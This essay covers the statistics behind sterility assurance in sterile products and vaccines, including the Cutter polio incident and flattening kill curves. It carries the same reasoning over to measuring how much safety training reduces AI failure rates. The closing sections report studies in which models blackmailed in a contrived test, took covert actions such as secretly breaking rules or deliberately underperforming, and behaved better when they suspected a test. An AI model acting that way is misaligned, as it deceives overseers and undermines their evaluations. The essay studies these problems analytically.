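A test that finds no surviving bacteria gives only a lower bound on the reduction. *Quantitative Suspension Test for the Evaluation of a Cold Sterilization System* (2025) compared a new low-temperature system with an autoclave, the standard steam sterilizer. Each was tested on about 6.5 million bacteria per millilitre and left too few to detect, so the paper reports a reduction of more than 6 logs for both. Since the test could miss up to 10 bacteria per millilitre, "more than 5.8" would be more accurate. The experiment could not show whether one system was far more lethal than the other.

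The laboratory can estimate the reduction by shortening the exposure until only some indicators show growth. Microbiologists call this the fraction-negative method. When an indicator has m survivors on average, the chance that it has none is e^(−m), so if r out of n indicators are sterile, the estimate is m = ln(n/r). In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards, 37 of 100 indicators with a million spores each are sterile after 24 minutes. This gives m = 0.99, a reduction of 6.0 logs, and a D-value of 4.0 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 4.1.

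The same guidance has an illustrative data set with 20 indicators at each exposure time. Treating each time separately gives the following estimates:

| Exposure (minutes) | Sterile indicators, of 20 | Survivors per indicator | Log reduction | D-value (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 26 | 15 | 0.29 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 28 | 19 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
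| 30 | 20 | Under 0.15 | Over 6.8 | Under 4.4 |

The D-value barely changes between 22 and 28 minutes, so the curve is still roughly straight between 5.5 and 7.3 logs. The complete kill at 30 minutes cannot show whether the curve is straight, and it supports a smaller reduction than the partial kill at 28 minutes, despite the longer exposure.

von Woedtke and Kramer argue that exact statements about killing power are possible only when some test organisms survive. By counting colonies at high numbers and using the fraction-negative method at low ones, they could follow a kill curve over roughly 8 logs.

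Manufacturers often skip partial kills because they are hard to produce. Nearly all the indicators grow after 22 minutes of exposure and none grow after 30, so the useful window is about two D-values wide. With a D-value of 1 minute, the window would last about two minutes, and a large chamber takes time to fill and empty. STERIS's *Traditional EO Monitoring* says the 1994 ethylene oxide standard required partial-kill studies from manufacturers who wanted to release products on process records alone. It adds that the necessary exposure times were extremely difficult to achieve and the work was often expensive.

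### Setting a radiation dose

Testing under ISO 11137, the standard for sterilizing with radiation, uses the microbes already on the product instead of added spores. These are a mixture of species, some much more resistant to radiation than others, so a single D-value cannot describe them. The standard assumes a typical mixture, called the standard distribution of resistances, that includes some highly resistant groups. Its table of absorbed radiation doses, measured in kilograys (kGy), is derived from this mixture.

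Susanto and colleagues had measured an average of 6.6 microbes per membrane. They rounded this up to 7, the next value in the table, and found these doses:

| Items still non-sterile | Dose (kGy) | Extra dose for the last log (kGy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 in a million | 17.1 | 3.4 |

The researchers then gave 100 membranes 4.8 kGy, a dose deliberately too weak to sterilize them all, and cultured each one for 14 days. If the membranes' own microbes are as resistant as the assumed mixture, about one membrane should show growth. One did, and the standard allows up to two, so they accepted the table and set the sterilization dose at 17.1 kGy.

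The test confirms the table only roughly. A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 at the test dose would pass 92 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 20 would pass about 12 percent of the time. A pass rules out only rates above about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Nobody tests the membranes' survival at the lower rates in the table. The step from 4.8 to 17.1 kGy, which makes up 72 percent of the final dose, depends on the assumed mixture.

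The table does allow for a flattening kill curve, since each further tenfold reduction in surviving microbes takes more radiation than the last. A straight line from 7 microbes through the 1-in-100 point would reach one in a million at about 11.5 kGy. According to the table, that dose would leave about 1 membrane in 20,000 non-sterile, roughly 50 times the target.

Manufacturers that cannot spare 100 items can use VDmax, a variant of the method that starts from a fixed dose, often 25 kGy, and checks it with only ten items. *Substantiation of 25 kGy radiation sterilization dose* (2014) used it for grafts of amniotic membrane (tissue from the sac that surrounds a fetus). The tissue bank irradiated ten grafts from each of four batches at between 6.1 and 8.2 kGy and accepted a batch if fewer than two grafts showed microbial growth. Passing that test rules out only failure rates above about 39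 percent at the test dose, so the one-in-a-million claim depends even more on the assumptions behind the table. Lambert and colleagues still consider the variant very valuable for tissue banks, whose batches are too small for the other methods.

### What carries the claim across the untested four logs

Starting with more spores would only slightly narrow the four-log gap between the lowest survival rate that laboratories can measure and the target of 10⁻⁶. In *Establishing Sterility Assurance for Bacillus canaveralius 29669 Spores Under High Heat Exposure*, a study of how to sterilize spacecraft parts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Dean, DiNicola and colleagues (2022) estimated that a direct test of 10⁻⁶ would need 10¹² organisms on one small metal plate. The spores would also have to lie in a single layer, because spores underneath others may escape some of the heat. At the spore size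 the team measured, that layer would cover about a square metre.

The extrapolation therefore relies on a theory of how spores die. Dean and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a D-value assumes that survival is "memoryless", meaning that a spore's chance of surviving the next minute does not depend on how long it has already survived. If so, a spore still alive after 6 minutes has the same one-in-a-million chance of surviving another 6 as a fresh spore has of surviving the first 6, and a 6-log test supports a 12-log claim. Dean and colleagues defend this assumption for their own experiments by arguing that spores cannot repair themselves at such high temperatures.

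The spores must also be equally hard to kill. If a small minority is harder to kill, most survivors of the first 6 minutes will belong to it, and the second 6 minutes will kill a smaller fraction. Using many spores gives some protection, because ten indicators hold 10 million spores and will probably include any variant more common than one in 10 million. A rarer variant would do little harm on a product that carries ten microbes per item, since fewer than one item in a million would have it. But suppliers grow indicator spores in a laboratory from a selected strain, so they may lack a variant that is common in a factory.

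Overkill cycles also give the manufacturer a large margin. The worst bioburden that Agalloco considers realistic for steam is 1,000 spores with a D-value of 0.5 minutes. In a 12-minute cycle, these would fall to one survivor per 100 items after 2.5 minutes, leaving 9.5 minutes for the remaining four logs, which would take only 2 minutes at the same rate. The D-value could therefore rise almost fivefold in the untested range and the item would still reach 10⁻⁶. For an item that carried a million spores with a D-value of 1 minute, the cycle would leave no margin. The claim for ordinary products is credible mainly because they are much easier to sterilize than the indicators, and it depends much less on knowing the exact shape of the curve.

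Agalloco sees little scientific reason to keep using half-cycle doubling with steam, since the extra heat can damage rubber stoppers, tubing and filters. But a manufacturer that shortens the cycle to suit the measured bioburden relies more on that measurement and on the kill curve. Radiation doses fitted to a low bioburden involve the same trade-off, although much of a load receives more than the minimum dose. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, doses range from 20 to 31 kGy across the load, and the SAL ranges from 10⁻⁶ to nearly 10⁻⁹.

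### Releasing products on process records

Validation covers only the conditions that the manufacturer tested, so it has to show that each later cycle reproduced them. For steam, it records time and temperature. Since the temperature varies during a cycle, engineers convert each minute into the equivalent time at 121.1 °C:

equivalent minutes = actual minutes × 10^((T − 121.1)/10),

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The 10 in the exponent is the conventional value for the number of degrees that changes the D-value tenfold. A minute at 111.1 °C counts as a tenth of a minute, and a minute at 131.1 °C counts as ten. The engineer adds these up, divides by the D-value and gets the log reduction for that cycle. For radiation, dosimeters in the load record the dose.

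Once a manufacturer has validated this link between physical measurements and killing power, it may be able to release products based on the records alone, without putting spores in every load. This is called parametric release. If the manufacturer still uses indicators, both they and the physical records have to meet their limits, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, so a strip with no growth cannot make up for a bad temperature record. The Bureau also calls for an investigation when an indicator shows unexpected growth, and the lot may be rejected.

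Process records show the radiation dose but not changes in the microbes it has to kill, so radiation users also repeat the weak-dose test from time to time. *Non-Sterile Gloves as a Source of Radiation-Tolerant Microorganisms* (2023) describes a product that normally carried about 15 microbes and received at least 25 kGy. The investigators periodically gave ten finished items 7.6 kGy and identified whatever grew. They traced radiation-tolerant organisms to non-sterile gloves.

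### The five premises

The claim that at most one item in a million is non-sterile depends on five premises:

1. The starting load is bounded. Expected survivors rise in proportion to the average number of microbes, so items that are ten times dirtier than the manufacturer believes have ten times the failure rate.

2. The kill curve keeps its shape below the observed range. It may be a straight line or the bending curve behind the radiation table, but it must not flatten more than the calculation allows.

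3. The challenge organism is at least as resistant as anything present. Dean and colleagues worked with a bacterium from the clean rooms where NASA assembled its Viking Mars landers. Its spores are 30 times as resistant to dry heat as the standard indicator. A cycle that achieves 12 logs on the indicator would achieve only 0.4 on these spores, leaving about 40 percent of them alive.

4. Every item receives the dose. If one corner of an autoclave stays 3 °C cooler than the rest, its D-value doubles, and a cycle designed for 12 logs delivers 6.

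5. Nothing gets in afterwards. A leaking seal can let microbes into an item that left the sterilizer in perfect condition. Lambert and colleagues estimate that showing by direct tests that packaging preserves an SAL of 10⁻⁶ until the end of its shelf life would take about three million samples, and current packaging tests do not show it.

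## How the sterilization inference has failed

In April 1955, American children caught polio from a vaccine that its developer had calculated should contain no live virus. The calculation worked like the one behind the sterility assurance level, with poliovirus in place of spores and formaldehyde in place of steam. It failed because the kill curve changed shape below the range anyone had observed.

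### Salk's straight line

Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, made his vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and treating it with formaldehyde, which gradually destroys the virus's ability to infect but leaves it able to trigger antibodies. According to Quillette's *It works! It works! It works!* (2021), one dose held about a million infectious particles before treatment, 100,000 after 12 hours, 10,000 after 24 hours and a single one after 72. On a logarithmic scale, these points lay on a straight line. Salk reasoned that three more days would leave one particle in a million doses, and another three would leave one in a trillion, more doses than the world could use.

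In 1956, Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, three statisticians at the US National Institutes of Health, examined this argument in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*. They used a version of the line in which the virus dies slightly faster. They measured virus in infectious doses, where one infectious dose is the amount that infects half of the tissue cultures that receive it. Half a cubic centimetre of untreated virus contained a million infectious doses, and after 2.5 days it contained one. Laboratories could not easily follow the virus further, because most samples of that size would then contain none. Extending the line to day 6 gives one infectious dose in 125 million cubic centimetres, and an injection was about one cubic centimetre.

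Salk and his colleagues wrote that if the treatment lasted three times as long as the virus took to fall to the lowest detectable level, "the margin of safety which guarantees absolute safety has been assured". The half-cycle method for sterile goods doubles the time, so Salk's margin was larger.

In a 1954 trial, about 420,000 children received the vaccine, and it paralysed none of them. By the rule of three, that result rules out a rate of vaccine-caused paralysis above about one in 140,000. The vaccine that Cutter Laboratories sold a year later paralysed roughly one in 6,600 of the people who received it. At that rate, about 64 children in the trial would have been paralysed, so the clean result was strong evidence that the trial lots were safer.

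But the lots sold in 1955 came from a different process. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), only two manufacturers supplied the trial, and the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories all had to test the vaccine before anyone used it. Of the first six experimental lots that the government laboratory tested, two contained live virus, and another two had failed the manufacturer's own tests. Once the trial succeeded, the government licensed six manufacturers and released most lots after reviewing their paperwork. It completed its own tissue-culture tests on about half the lots before release, and monkey tests on only six.

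On 26 April 1955, two weeks after licensing, health officials learned of six cases of polio in children who had received Cutter's vaccine. Cutter recalled all of it the next day. By October, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, had counted 204 cases linked to the vaccine: 79 in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in their communities. Of these, 158 involved paralysis, and 11 people died.

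Other counts differ somewhat. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributes over 250 cases to the vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 cases of severe paralysis, 10 deaths and about 120,000 contaminated doses. Roughly 400,000 people received the vaccine, so nearly one dose in three contained live virus, whereas the straight-line extrapolation had predicted about one in 125 million after six days.

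### A minority out of the formaldehyde's reach

Cornfield and colleagues explained how extrapolating from a line that was straight for 2.5 days could still mislead. In their example, formaldehyde kills nearly all the virus at Salk's rate, but bits of tissue completely shield one particle in 100 million. (The paper prints the shielded share as one in a million, but its other figures imply one in 100 million.) At 2.5 days, the shielded virus is only about 1 percent of what is left, too little to notice on the graph. By day 4 it is nearly all that is left, and the curve goes flat, with one infectious dose remaining in every 50 cubic centimetres however long the treatment lasts.

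They also considered a mixture in which a large minority of the virus dies more slowly but none of it is completely protected. This curve bends visibly within the first two days, so it looks worse than the curve with the shielded minority. By day 6, though, the mixture is a hundred times less infectious:

| Assumption about the virus | Infectious doses per half cubic centimetre after 2 days | Volume containing one infectious dose after 6 days |
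|---|---|---|
| All particles die at the same rate | 16 | 125 million cubic centimetres |
| One in 100 million is completely shielded | 16 | 50 cubic centimetres |
| A large minority dies more slowly | 89 | 5,000 cubic centimetres |

The straight line's prediction for day 6 therefore holds only if no more than about one virus particle in 250 trillion was completely shielded. No measurement during the first 2.5 days could have established a limit anywhere near that low.

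The statisticians then looked at real curves from one manufacturer, which had made five successive lots of vaccine from 104 separately treated batches, each containing one type of virus. Twelve of these batches still contained live virus when the treatment was supposed to be complete. Cornfield and colleagues fitted parabolas to the kill curves of all 12 and of 17 of the 92 batches that had passed. All but three of the 29 curves bent upwards, so a straight line would underestimate the remaining virus. On average, the bend made more than a fivefold difference after 50 hours.

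The curves of the failed batches bent no more than those of the batches that passed, with an average bend of 0.66 logs for the failures and 0.75 for the passes. With only 29 curves and widely spread values, the comparison could have missed a small difference, and some of the batches that passed may have contained virus that the test didn't detect. But if the early part of the curve reliably predicted the end, the two groups should have differed clearly.

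### Was the manufacturer to blame?

A defender of the straight line could reply that Cutter had made the vaccine badly. Dhawan and colleagues list insufficient inactivation and inadequate safety testing among Cutter's problems. Case rates also differed greatly between its lots, which suggests that the factory did not treat them all alike. Langmuir and colleagues found about 152 cases per 100,000 injections for two lots that they could not always tell apart, 12 to 15 for five others, and none for another two.

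But carelessness at one factory cannot explain everything. The Public Health Service reviewed the experience of all the manufacturers and found that live virus had turned up "not infrequently" after the treatment should have killed it all. Some lots still contained live virus after nine days. Before the trial, Sven Gard in Sweden had presented results showing that Salk's procedure did not work reliably, but according to Dhawan and colleagues, Salk did not make the changes that Gard's group proposed. Quillette reports that for several years after the accident, Salk was the only scientist who still believed that the line stayed straight.

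Manufacturers of animal vaccines had similar trouble with formaldehyde. Researchers reported in the 1950s that it did not kill foot-and-mouth virus at a constant rate, according to *Efficacy of Binary Ethylenimine in the Inactivation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus*, and since the 1980s most manufacturers have used a different chemical. Vaccines against Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread from horses to people, contained virus that had survived the treatment. Dhawan and colleagues say investigators traced many outbreaks between the late 1930s and the early 1970s to these vaccines, while *Current Understanding of the Molecular Basis of Venezuelan Equine Encephalitis Virus Pathogenesis* treats the link only as a suspicion. In 1973, manufacturers switched to a weakened strain, which meant a vaccine could be safe even if some of the virus survived. Major outbreaks then stopped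 for nearly 20 years.

### What product testing could add

Cornfield and colleagues concluded that manufacturers needed to test the vaccine itself, however good they believed the process to be. But a single test of 500 cubic centimetres would pass a lot containing five virus particles per litre 8 percent of the time, so they proposed judging each lot together with the lots made before it.

Suppose a manufacturer tests v cubic centimetres of every lot and a fraction Y of a long series of lots passes. The share of contaminated cubic centimetres in the vaccine it releases is then at most

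1 − Y^(1/v).

If 80 percent of lots pass a test of 4,500 cubic centimetres, at most about 5 in every 100,000 cubic centimetres of released vaccine contain live virus. This bound holds however much contamination varies from lot to lot, and it requires no kill curve, but it is far above one in 125 million. To be 95 percent confident of even one in 100,000, a manufacturer would need 61 lots in a row to pass a test of 5,000 cubic centimetres each. That is about 300,000 cubic centimetres in total, which matches the rule of three.

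The calculation also depends on knowing how many lots failed. The Public Health Service found that the manufacturers' records covered only the lots they wanted to release, not the ones they had discarded. The records therefore could not show whether a company had discarded half its lots or none. An AI developer leaves out the same information when it trains and tests a model repeatedly but publishes only the final clean result.

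The other requirement is that the test be at least as sensitive to live virus as a child is. Some evidence suggested that it was. After the accident, laboratories retested 16 of the 17 Cutter lots and found live virus in all six that had caused an excess of polio, as well as in two that had not.

One lot from another company, Wyeth, is harder to explain. Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected that it had caused several cases in Maryland, yet repeated tests in tissue culture and monkeys found no virus in it. One possible explanation is M. V. Veldee's suggestion, in a letter published in 1955, that formaldehyde might harden the protein around some virus particles. Those particles would be unable to infect a tissue culture, but enzymes in a living body could set them free. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no evidence for or against this. If it were true, the particles most likely to survive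 the treatment would also be the most likely to be missed by the tissue-culture test.

### Flattening curves in sterilization

Bacterial spores can also die more and more slowly as fewer remain, which microbiologists call tailing. von Woedtke and Kramer followed spores of *Bacillus subtilis* from a million per object down to one per hundred objects, using chemical or radiation treatments instead of heat. None of the kill curves was straight over that range. Some fell steeply at first and then became much flatter, so the last few spores were far harder to kill than the rest.

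A manufacturer who extrapolated from the steep part of the curve would stop the treatment much too early, while one who extrapolated from the flat part would need conditions too extreme to use. Von Woedtke and Kramer found similar curves in older work on hydrogen peroxide and radiation. In one experiment, a radiation dose of 1 kGy killed 99.9 percent of the organisms, but killing the remaining 0.1 percent took at least five times that dose.

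The usual explanation for the flattening is that some spores are more resistant than others, but von Woedtke and Kramer think it may also be a general feature of killing without heat, even when the spores are all alike. In either case, the curve may continue to flatten below one survivor per hundred objects, where nobody can measure it. They conclude that nobody can show a non-thermal method reaches 10⁻⁶, and that only steam and dry heat should be called sterilization. For other methods, they would extrapolate only one log beyond the data, to 10⁻³, the basis for the loosest of their proposed tiers.

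Their experiments support the warning better than so broad a conclusion. They tested their own gentle methods, and they only hypothesize that all non-thermal methods behave this way. The standard table of radiation doses already allows for some flattening. A process may reach 10⁻⁶ even if nobody can show that it does, especially on items that start with few microbes.

Heat may also deserve a little less trust. von Woedtke and Kramer say only that a straight curve is possible for heat, and they cite other researchers who doubt it. Dean and colleagues report that the 1970s D-values NASA used for temperatures above 200 °C are unsuitable for predicting reductions of more than 3 logs. Yet NASA's rule for complete sterility, half a second at 500 °C, assumes a 12-log reduction.

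### Organisms tougher than the test organism

A straight curve for the challenge organism is little help if the product carries a more resistant organism. In the 1990s, manufacturers found a mould called *Pyronema domesticum* growing on cotton medical products that they had treated with ethylene oxide. The mould forms hard, compact bodies that can survive a gas cycle strong enough to kill the usual indicator spores. Indicators placed among the cotton could therefore pass while the cotton was still contaminated.

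*Bacillus canaveralius*, the heat-resistant bacterium from the Viking clean rooms, poses the same problem for dry heat. Its D-value at 150 °C is about 40 minutes, so a 12-log reduction takes about eight hours. The standard indicator dies thirty times faster, so the same reduction would take only about 16 minutes. Nobody knows exactly why the species is so resistant, although Dean and colleagues mention a gene that resembles one from a microbe that lives in extremely hot places. Clean rooms may favour such organisms, because cleaning removes their weaker competitors.

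NASA responded by making *B. canaveralius* its new test organism for heat. That protects against this species, but not against a still tougher one that nobody has found. Standards for sterile goods require manufacturers to show that their indicator is harder to kill than the product's own microbes. Lambert and colleagues say it is critical to keep monitoring how numerous and resistant those microbes are. But monitoring can find only organisms that grow under the laboratory's conditions and are common enough to appear in its samples.

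The polio vaccine had this problem too. The monkey kidney cells used to grow poliovirus sometimes carried another virus, SV40, which the formaldehyde did not reliably kill. Even an accurate kill curve for poliovirus could not have shown that SV40 survived. Dhawan and colleagues report that millions of people received polio vaccine containing SV40 between 1955 and 1963.

### Bottles that the heat did not reach

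In 1972, patients at a hospital in Devonport, England, died after receiving contaminated drip fluid. The manufacturer had autoclaved the bottles, but part of the load had not become hot enough. Neither the kill curve nor the choice of test organism was at fault.

Air trapped in an autoclave can cause this kind of failure by keeping steam away from some of the bottles. Suppose that most of a load spends 15 minutes at 121 °C while the bottom third reaches only 100 °C. By the usual conversion, the bottles at the bottom receive the equivalent of about seven seconds at 121 °C. Spores with a D-value of 1 minute would be reduced by 15 logs in the hot bottles, but about three quarters of them would survive in the cold ones. A sterility test that sampled only the hot bottles would not detect the surviving spores.

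Such faults limit how low the overall failure rate can be. If a fault leaves a third of a load contaminated, it can occur in only one load in about 330,000 if the average is to stay at one contaminated item in a million, even if the process never fails in any other way. For a factory that runs ten loads a day, that is one fault about every 90 years. The kill curve provides no evidence about how often a drain blocks or an operator ignores a low temperature reading. A calculated SAL of 10⁻⁶ is the chance of contamination when the equipment works, and manufacturers rely on monitoring to reject loads when it does not.

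### Why sterile goods have a better record

Lambert and colleagues defend the standard methods by citing their large safety margins, the control of microbes before sterilization and the monitoring of every load. They add that decades of studies by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no hospital infections linked to products sterilized in their final packaging. The Devonport incident occurred in Britain, so it does not contradict that record, but it shows that such infections are possible.

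The extra time in an overkill cycle protects well against microbes that die somewhat more slowly than expected, but not against microbes that the process cannot reach. In the shielded-virus model, ten more days of formaldehyde would not reduce the amount of live virus.

A low starting count protects against both. Polio vaccine started with about two million infectious doses in each cubic centimetre, so shielding one particle in 100 million was enough to contaminate about one injection in 50. The collagen membranes in the radiation example carried about seven microbes each. If one microbe in 100 million were completely shielded, only about one membrane in 14 million would remain contaminated, well within the target. This difference is probably a large part of why sterile devices have not had a disaster like Cutter's.

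The same calculation applies to the chatbot that, without safeguards, gives working weapon instructions in response to one in ten requests. For its failure rate to reach one in 100 million, the safeguards must work on nearly every request that would otherwise succeed. If they have no effect on just one in a million of those requests, the failure rate is at least one in 10 million, ten times the target, however well they work on the rest.

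The infection record is good evidence that sterile products do not often fail on the scale of Cutter's vaccine. But Cutter's failure was unusually easy to trace. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Idaho typically had about 11 polio cases between April and June in the early 1950s, but it had 88 in the same months of 1955. Paralysis usually began in the limb that had received the injection, and the cases clustered about a week after vaccination. An infected surgical wound offers few such clues to where the bacteria came from.

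How tightly the record limits the contamination rate therefore depends on the chance h that a contaminated item infects someone and the chance d that investigators trace the infection back to the item. If hospitals use n items and nobody traces an infection to any of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the contamination rate of 3/(n × h × d). Suppose hospitals have used 10 billion items, one contaminated item in 1,000 causes an infection, and investigators trace one such infection in 100. The bound is then about 3 in 100,000, or thirty times the sterility target of 10⁻⁶. If investigators trace only one infection in 10,000, the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. Decades without a traced infection are thus compatible with the target, but could also be compatible with a rate thousands of times higher.

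## Measuring how much safety training lowers the failure rate

AI developers lower a model's failure rate mainly by training it further after it has learned to predict text. Some of this safety training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can measure the failure rate before and after either kind of training and express the change as a log reduction:

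log reduction = log₁₀(rate before / rate after).

The chatbot that gives out weapon instructions needs 7 logs in all, from one in ten requests to one in 100 million.

Testing can show only part of that reduction. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a failure after training show a reduction of at least 2.5 logs, and three million show at least 5 logs. The developer has to extrapolate the rest, which requires the first two premises of the sterilization inference: a known starting rate and a curve that keeps its shape after failures become too rare to count.

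### Finding a starting load and a dose

The closest equivalent of the bioburden is a model's failure rate on a specified set of queries before training, and it depends on which queries are chosen. Suppose a developer samples one answer to each of many prompts and keeps only the prompts that produced a failure. If the model fails 10 percent of the time on each of those prompts, a second round of sampling will find a 10 percent failure rate. The rate will appear to have dropped from 100 percent to 10 percent, a one-log reduction, even though no training has taken place. The developer therefore has to measure the starting rate on fresh answers.

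Removing the bad examples from training data often fails to remove the behaviour, so counting them is less like counting microbes than it might seem. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The model had picked up odd traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. An older model, called the teacher, had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the same prompts from the data did not. The traits apparently came from the teacher through many examples that looked harmless, and the researchers still do not know which features of the data carried them.

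The dose could be the number of training steps, the number of examples or the amount of computation. These are all less well defined than a minute of steam at 121 °C, which has the same effect in any factory. The effect of a hundred training steps, for example, depends on the prompts, the grader and the size of each adjustment. A developer could define a D-value for training as the amount that lowers the failure rate tenfold, but would have to measure it again for each model and training recipe.

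### A thirtyfold drop in covert actions

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. The paper tests training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Since scheming is hard to observe directly, the paper counts covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

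Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, using deliberative alignment, in which the developer writes a set of principles and trains the model to reason about them before it acts. Here the principles were mainly a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers then tested both models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training tasks.

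| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.5 logs |
| o4-mini | 8.7 percent | 0.3 percent | 1.5 logs |

Getting about the same reduction in two models is encouraging. But a rate of 0.4 percent is still one in 250, and most covert actions in these tests would not be catastrophes. If a catastrophic behaviour started at 13 percent and had to reach one in 100 million, it would need a reduction of 7.1 logs, and this training would provide about a fifth of that. The study also measured the rate only before and after training, so it cannot show whether a second course of the same training would bring another 1.5 logs or almost nothing.

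The models often remarked in their written reasoning that someone was probably testing their alignment. The researchers showed experimentally that this awareness makes covert actions rarer and that its absence makes them more common, so they could not rule out that the awareness caused part of the reduction seen after training.

The effect could be large. If the trained o3 recognised 90 percent of the tests and never acted covertly in those, it would have to act covertly in 4 percent of the rest to produce an overall rate of 0.4 percent. If awareness had played no part before training, then training would have lowered the rate in unrecognised tests from 13 percent to 4, a reduction of only 0.5 logs. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why an assessor should ask for the failure rate among runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test.

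### Why a model need not follow a straight line

A strip of spores gives a straight kill curve because it holds many separate organisms, each with the same chance of dying in any minute.

A model has no such population, because a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produces every answer. One training step therefore changes the probabilities of all the failing answers together. This can be far more efficient than steam, since a single step may correct the same mistake on thousands of prompts, but a step may also leave a mistake unchanged or make it more likely. Unlike scalpels, which carry separate spores, copies of a model all share any fault that survives training, so running more copies does not create a population either.

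Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for what one step does to any trait of a model's answers. It is the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. When the trait is simply "this answer is a failure", the equation reduces to

new failure rate = old failure rate × w,

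where w is the average factor by which the step changes the probability of the answers that currently fail. If the step halves the probability of every failing answer, w is 0.5 and the failure rate halves.

The kill curve is straight only if w is the same at every step, but w is an average over the failures that remain. Training removes the failures that respond to it, so the ones that respond poorly make up a growing share and w drifts towards 1. Spores of unequal resistance behave the same way, but a developer has no standard prompt, equivalent to the challenge organism, that is known to be harder to correct than anything users will send.

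### A model with a few stubborn failures

Suppose that a chatbot fails on one request in ten. Each round of training cuts 99.9 percent of these failures tenfold and has no effect on the other 0.1 percent, perhaps because they occur only in a rare language that the training never includes. After r rounds, the failure rate is

0.1 × (0.999 × 10⁻ʳ + 0.001).

| Rounds of training | Failure rate on a straight line | Actual failure rate | Logs gained in the round |
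|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 910 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | Under 0.001 |

A developer who stopped measuring after two rounds would see an almost perfectly straight line. Telling one in 910 apart from one in 1,000 takes at least 400,000 test requests, and even then the two differ by only about two standard errors. The developer would probably extrapolate to seven rounds and announce a failure rate of one in 100 million, when the actual rate was ten thousand times higher. The polio vaccine statisticians described the same problem with their shielded virus particles. The bend is easier to see after three rounds, when 100,000 requests should produce about 20 failures instead of the 10 the line predicts.

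### Rare failures give training little to work with

Even without any stubborn minority, the curve can flatten, because RL learns from the answers that the model actually produces. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an equation that shows how strong this effect might be. Beam is a model with downloadable weights, and its developers wanted to predict which behaviours RL would strengthen. They used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training pushes it towards those that score above the group's average. For a behaviour that appears in a share π of the answers, they derived

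dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π).

Here L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), t is the amount of training, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The term g is how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. If the grader penalises a behaviour, g is negative and training makes the behaviour rarer.

When a failure is already rare, L is close to ln π and π(1 − π) is close to π. If c stands for 2κη times the size of g, the equation becomes

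dπ/dt = −cπ².

The equation for spores has no square, so the same proportion of them dies each minute. Here, the squared term means that when failures become ten times rarer, training also removes a ten times smaller proportion of them in each step. The solution is

π = π₀ / (1 + cπ₀t),

where π₀ is the starting rate. Once π is well below π₀, each further log takes about ten times as much training as the previous one. If one day of training lowers the rate from one in ten to one in 100, reaching one in 1,000 takes about ten days in total. On a straight kill curve, one in 100 million would take seven days. According to this equation, it would take about a million.

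Reflection AI does not draw this conclusion, which assumes that g stays constant. There is some reason to think it would. Suppose each group has 16 answers and the grader gives full marks to every answer except failures. Once failures are rarer than one per group, almost every group that contains a failure contains exactly one, and its score is about 4.1 standard deviations below the rest. The penalty for each failure therefore stays the same as failures become rarer, but fewer groups contain one. Beam's RL run generated over 100 million answers in four weeks on about 10,500 chips. A failure with a probability of one in 100 million would occur about once in a run of that size, even if every prompt gave it an opportunity.

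Developers can partly get around this by training on prompts that provoke the failure often. A jailbreak that works half the time produces plenty of failures to penalise, even if hardly any users would send it. This keeps π high on the training prompts, but it reduces other failures only if the correction carries over to them.

The evidence for the equation comes from common behaviours. With κη fitted to a single run, a companion equation for the reward predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether different graders would strengthen or weaken an unwanted habit. The habits included unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a rigid template, but nobody has checked the equation on a failure as rare as one in a million.

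### Other measured curves

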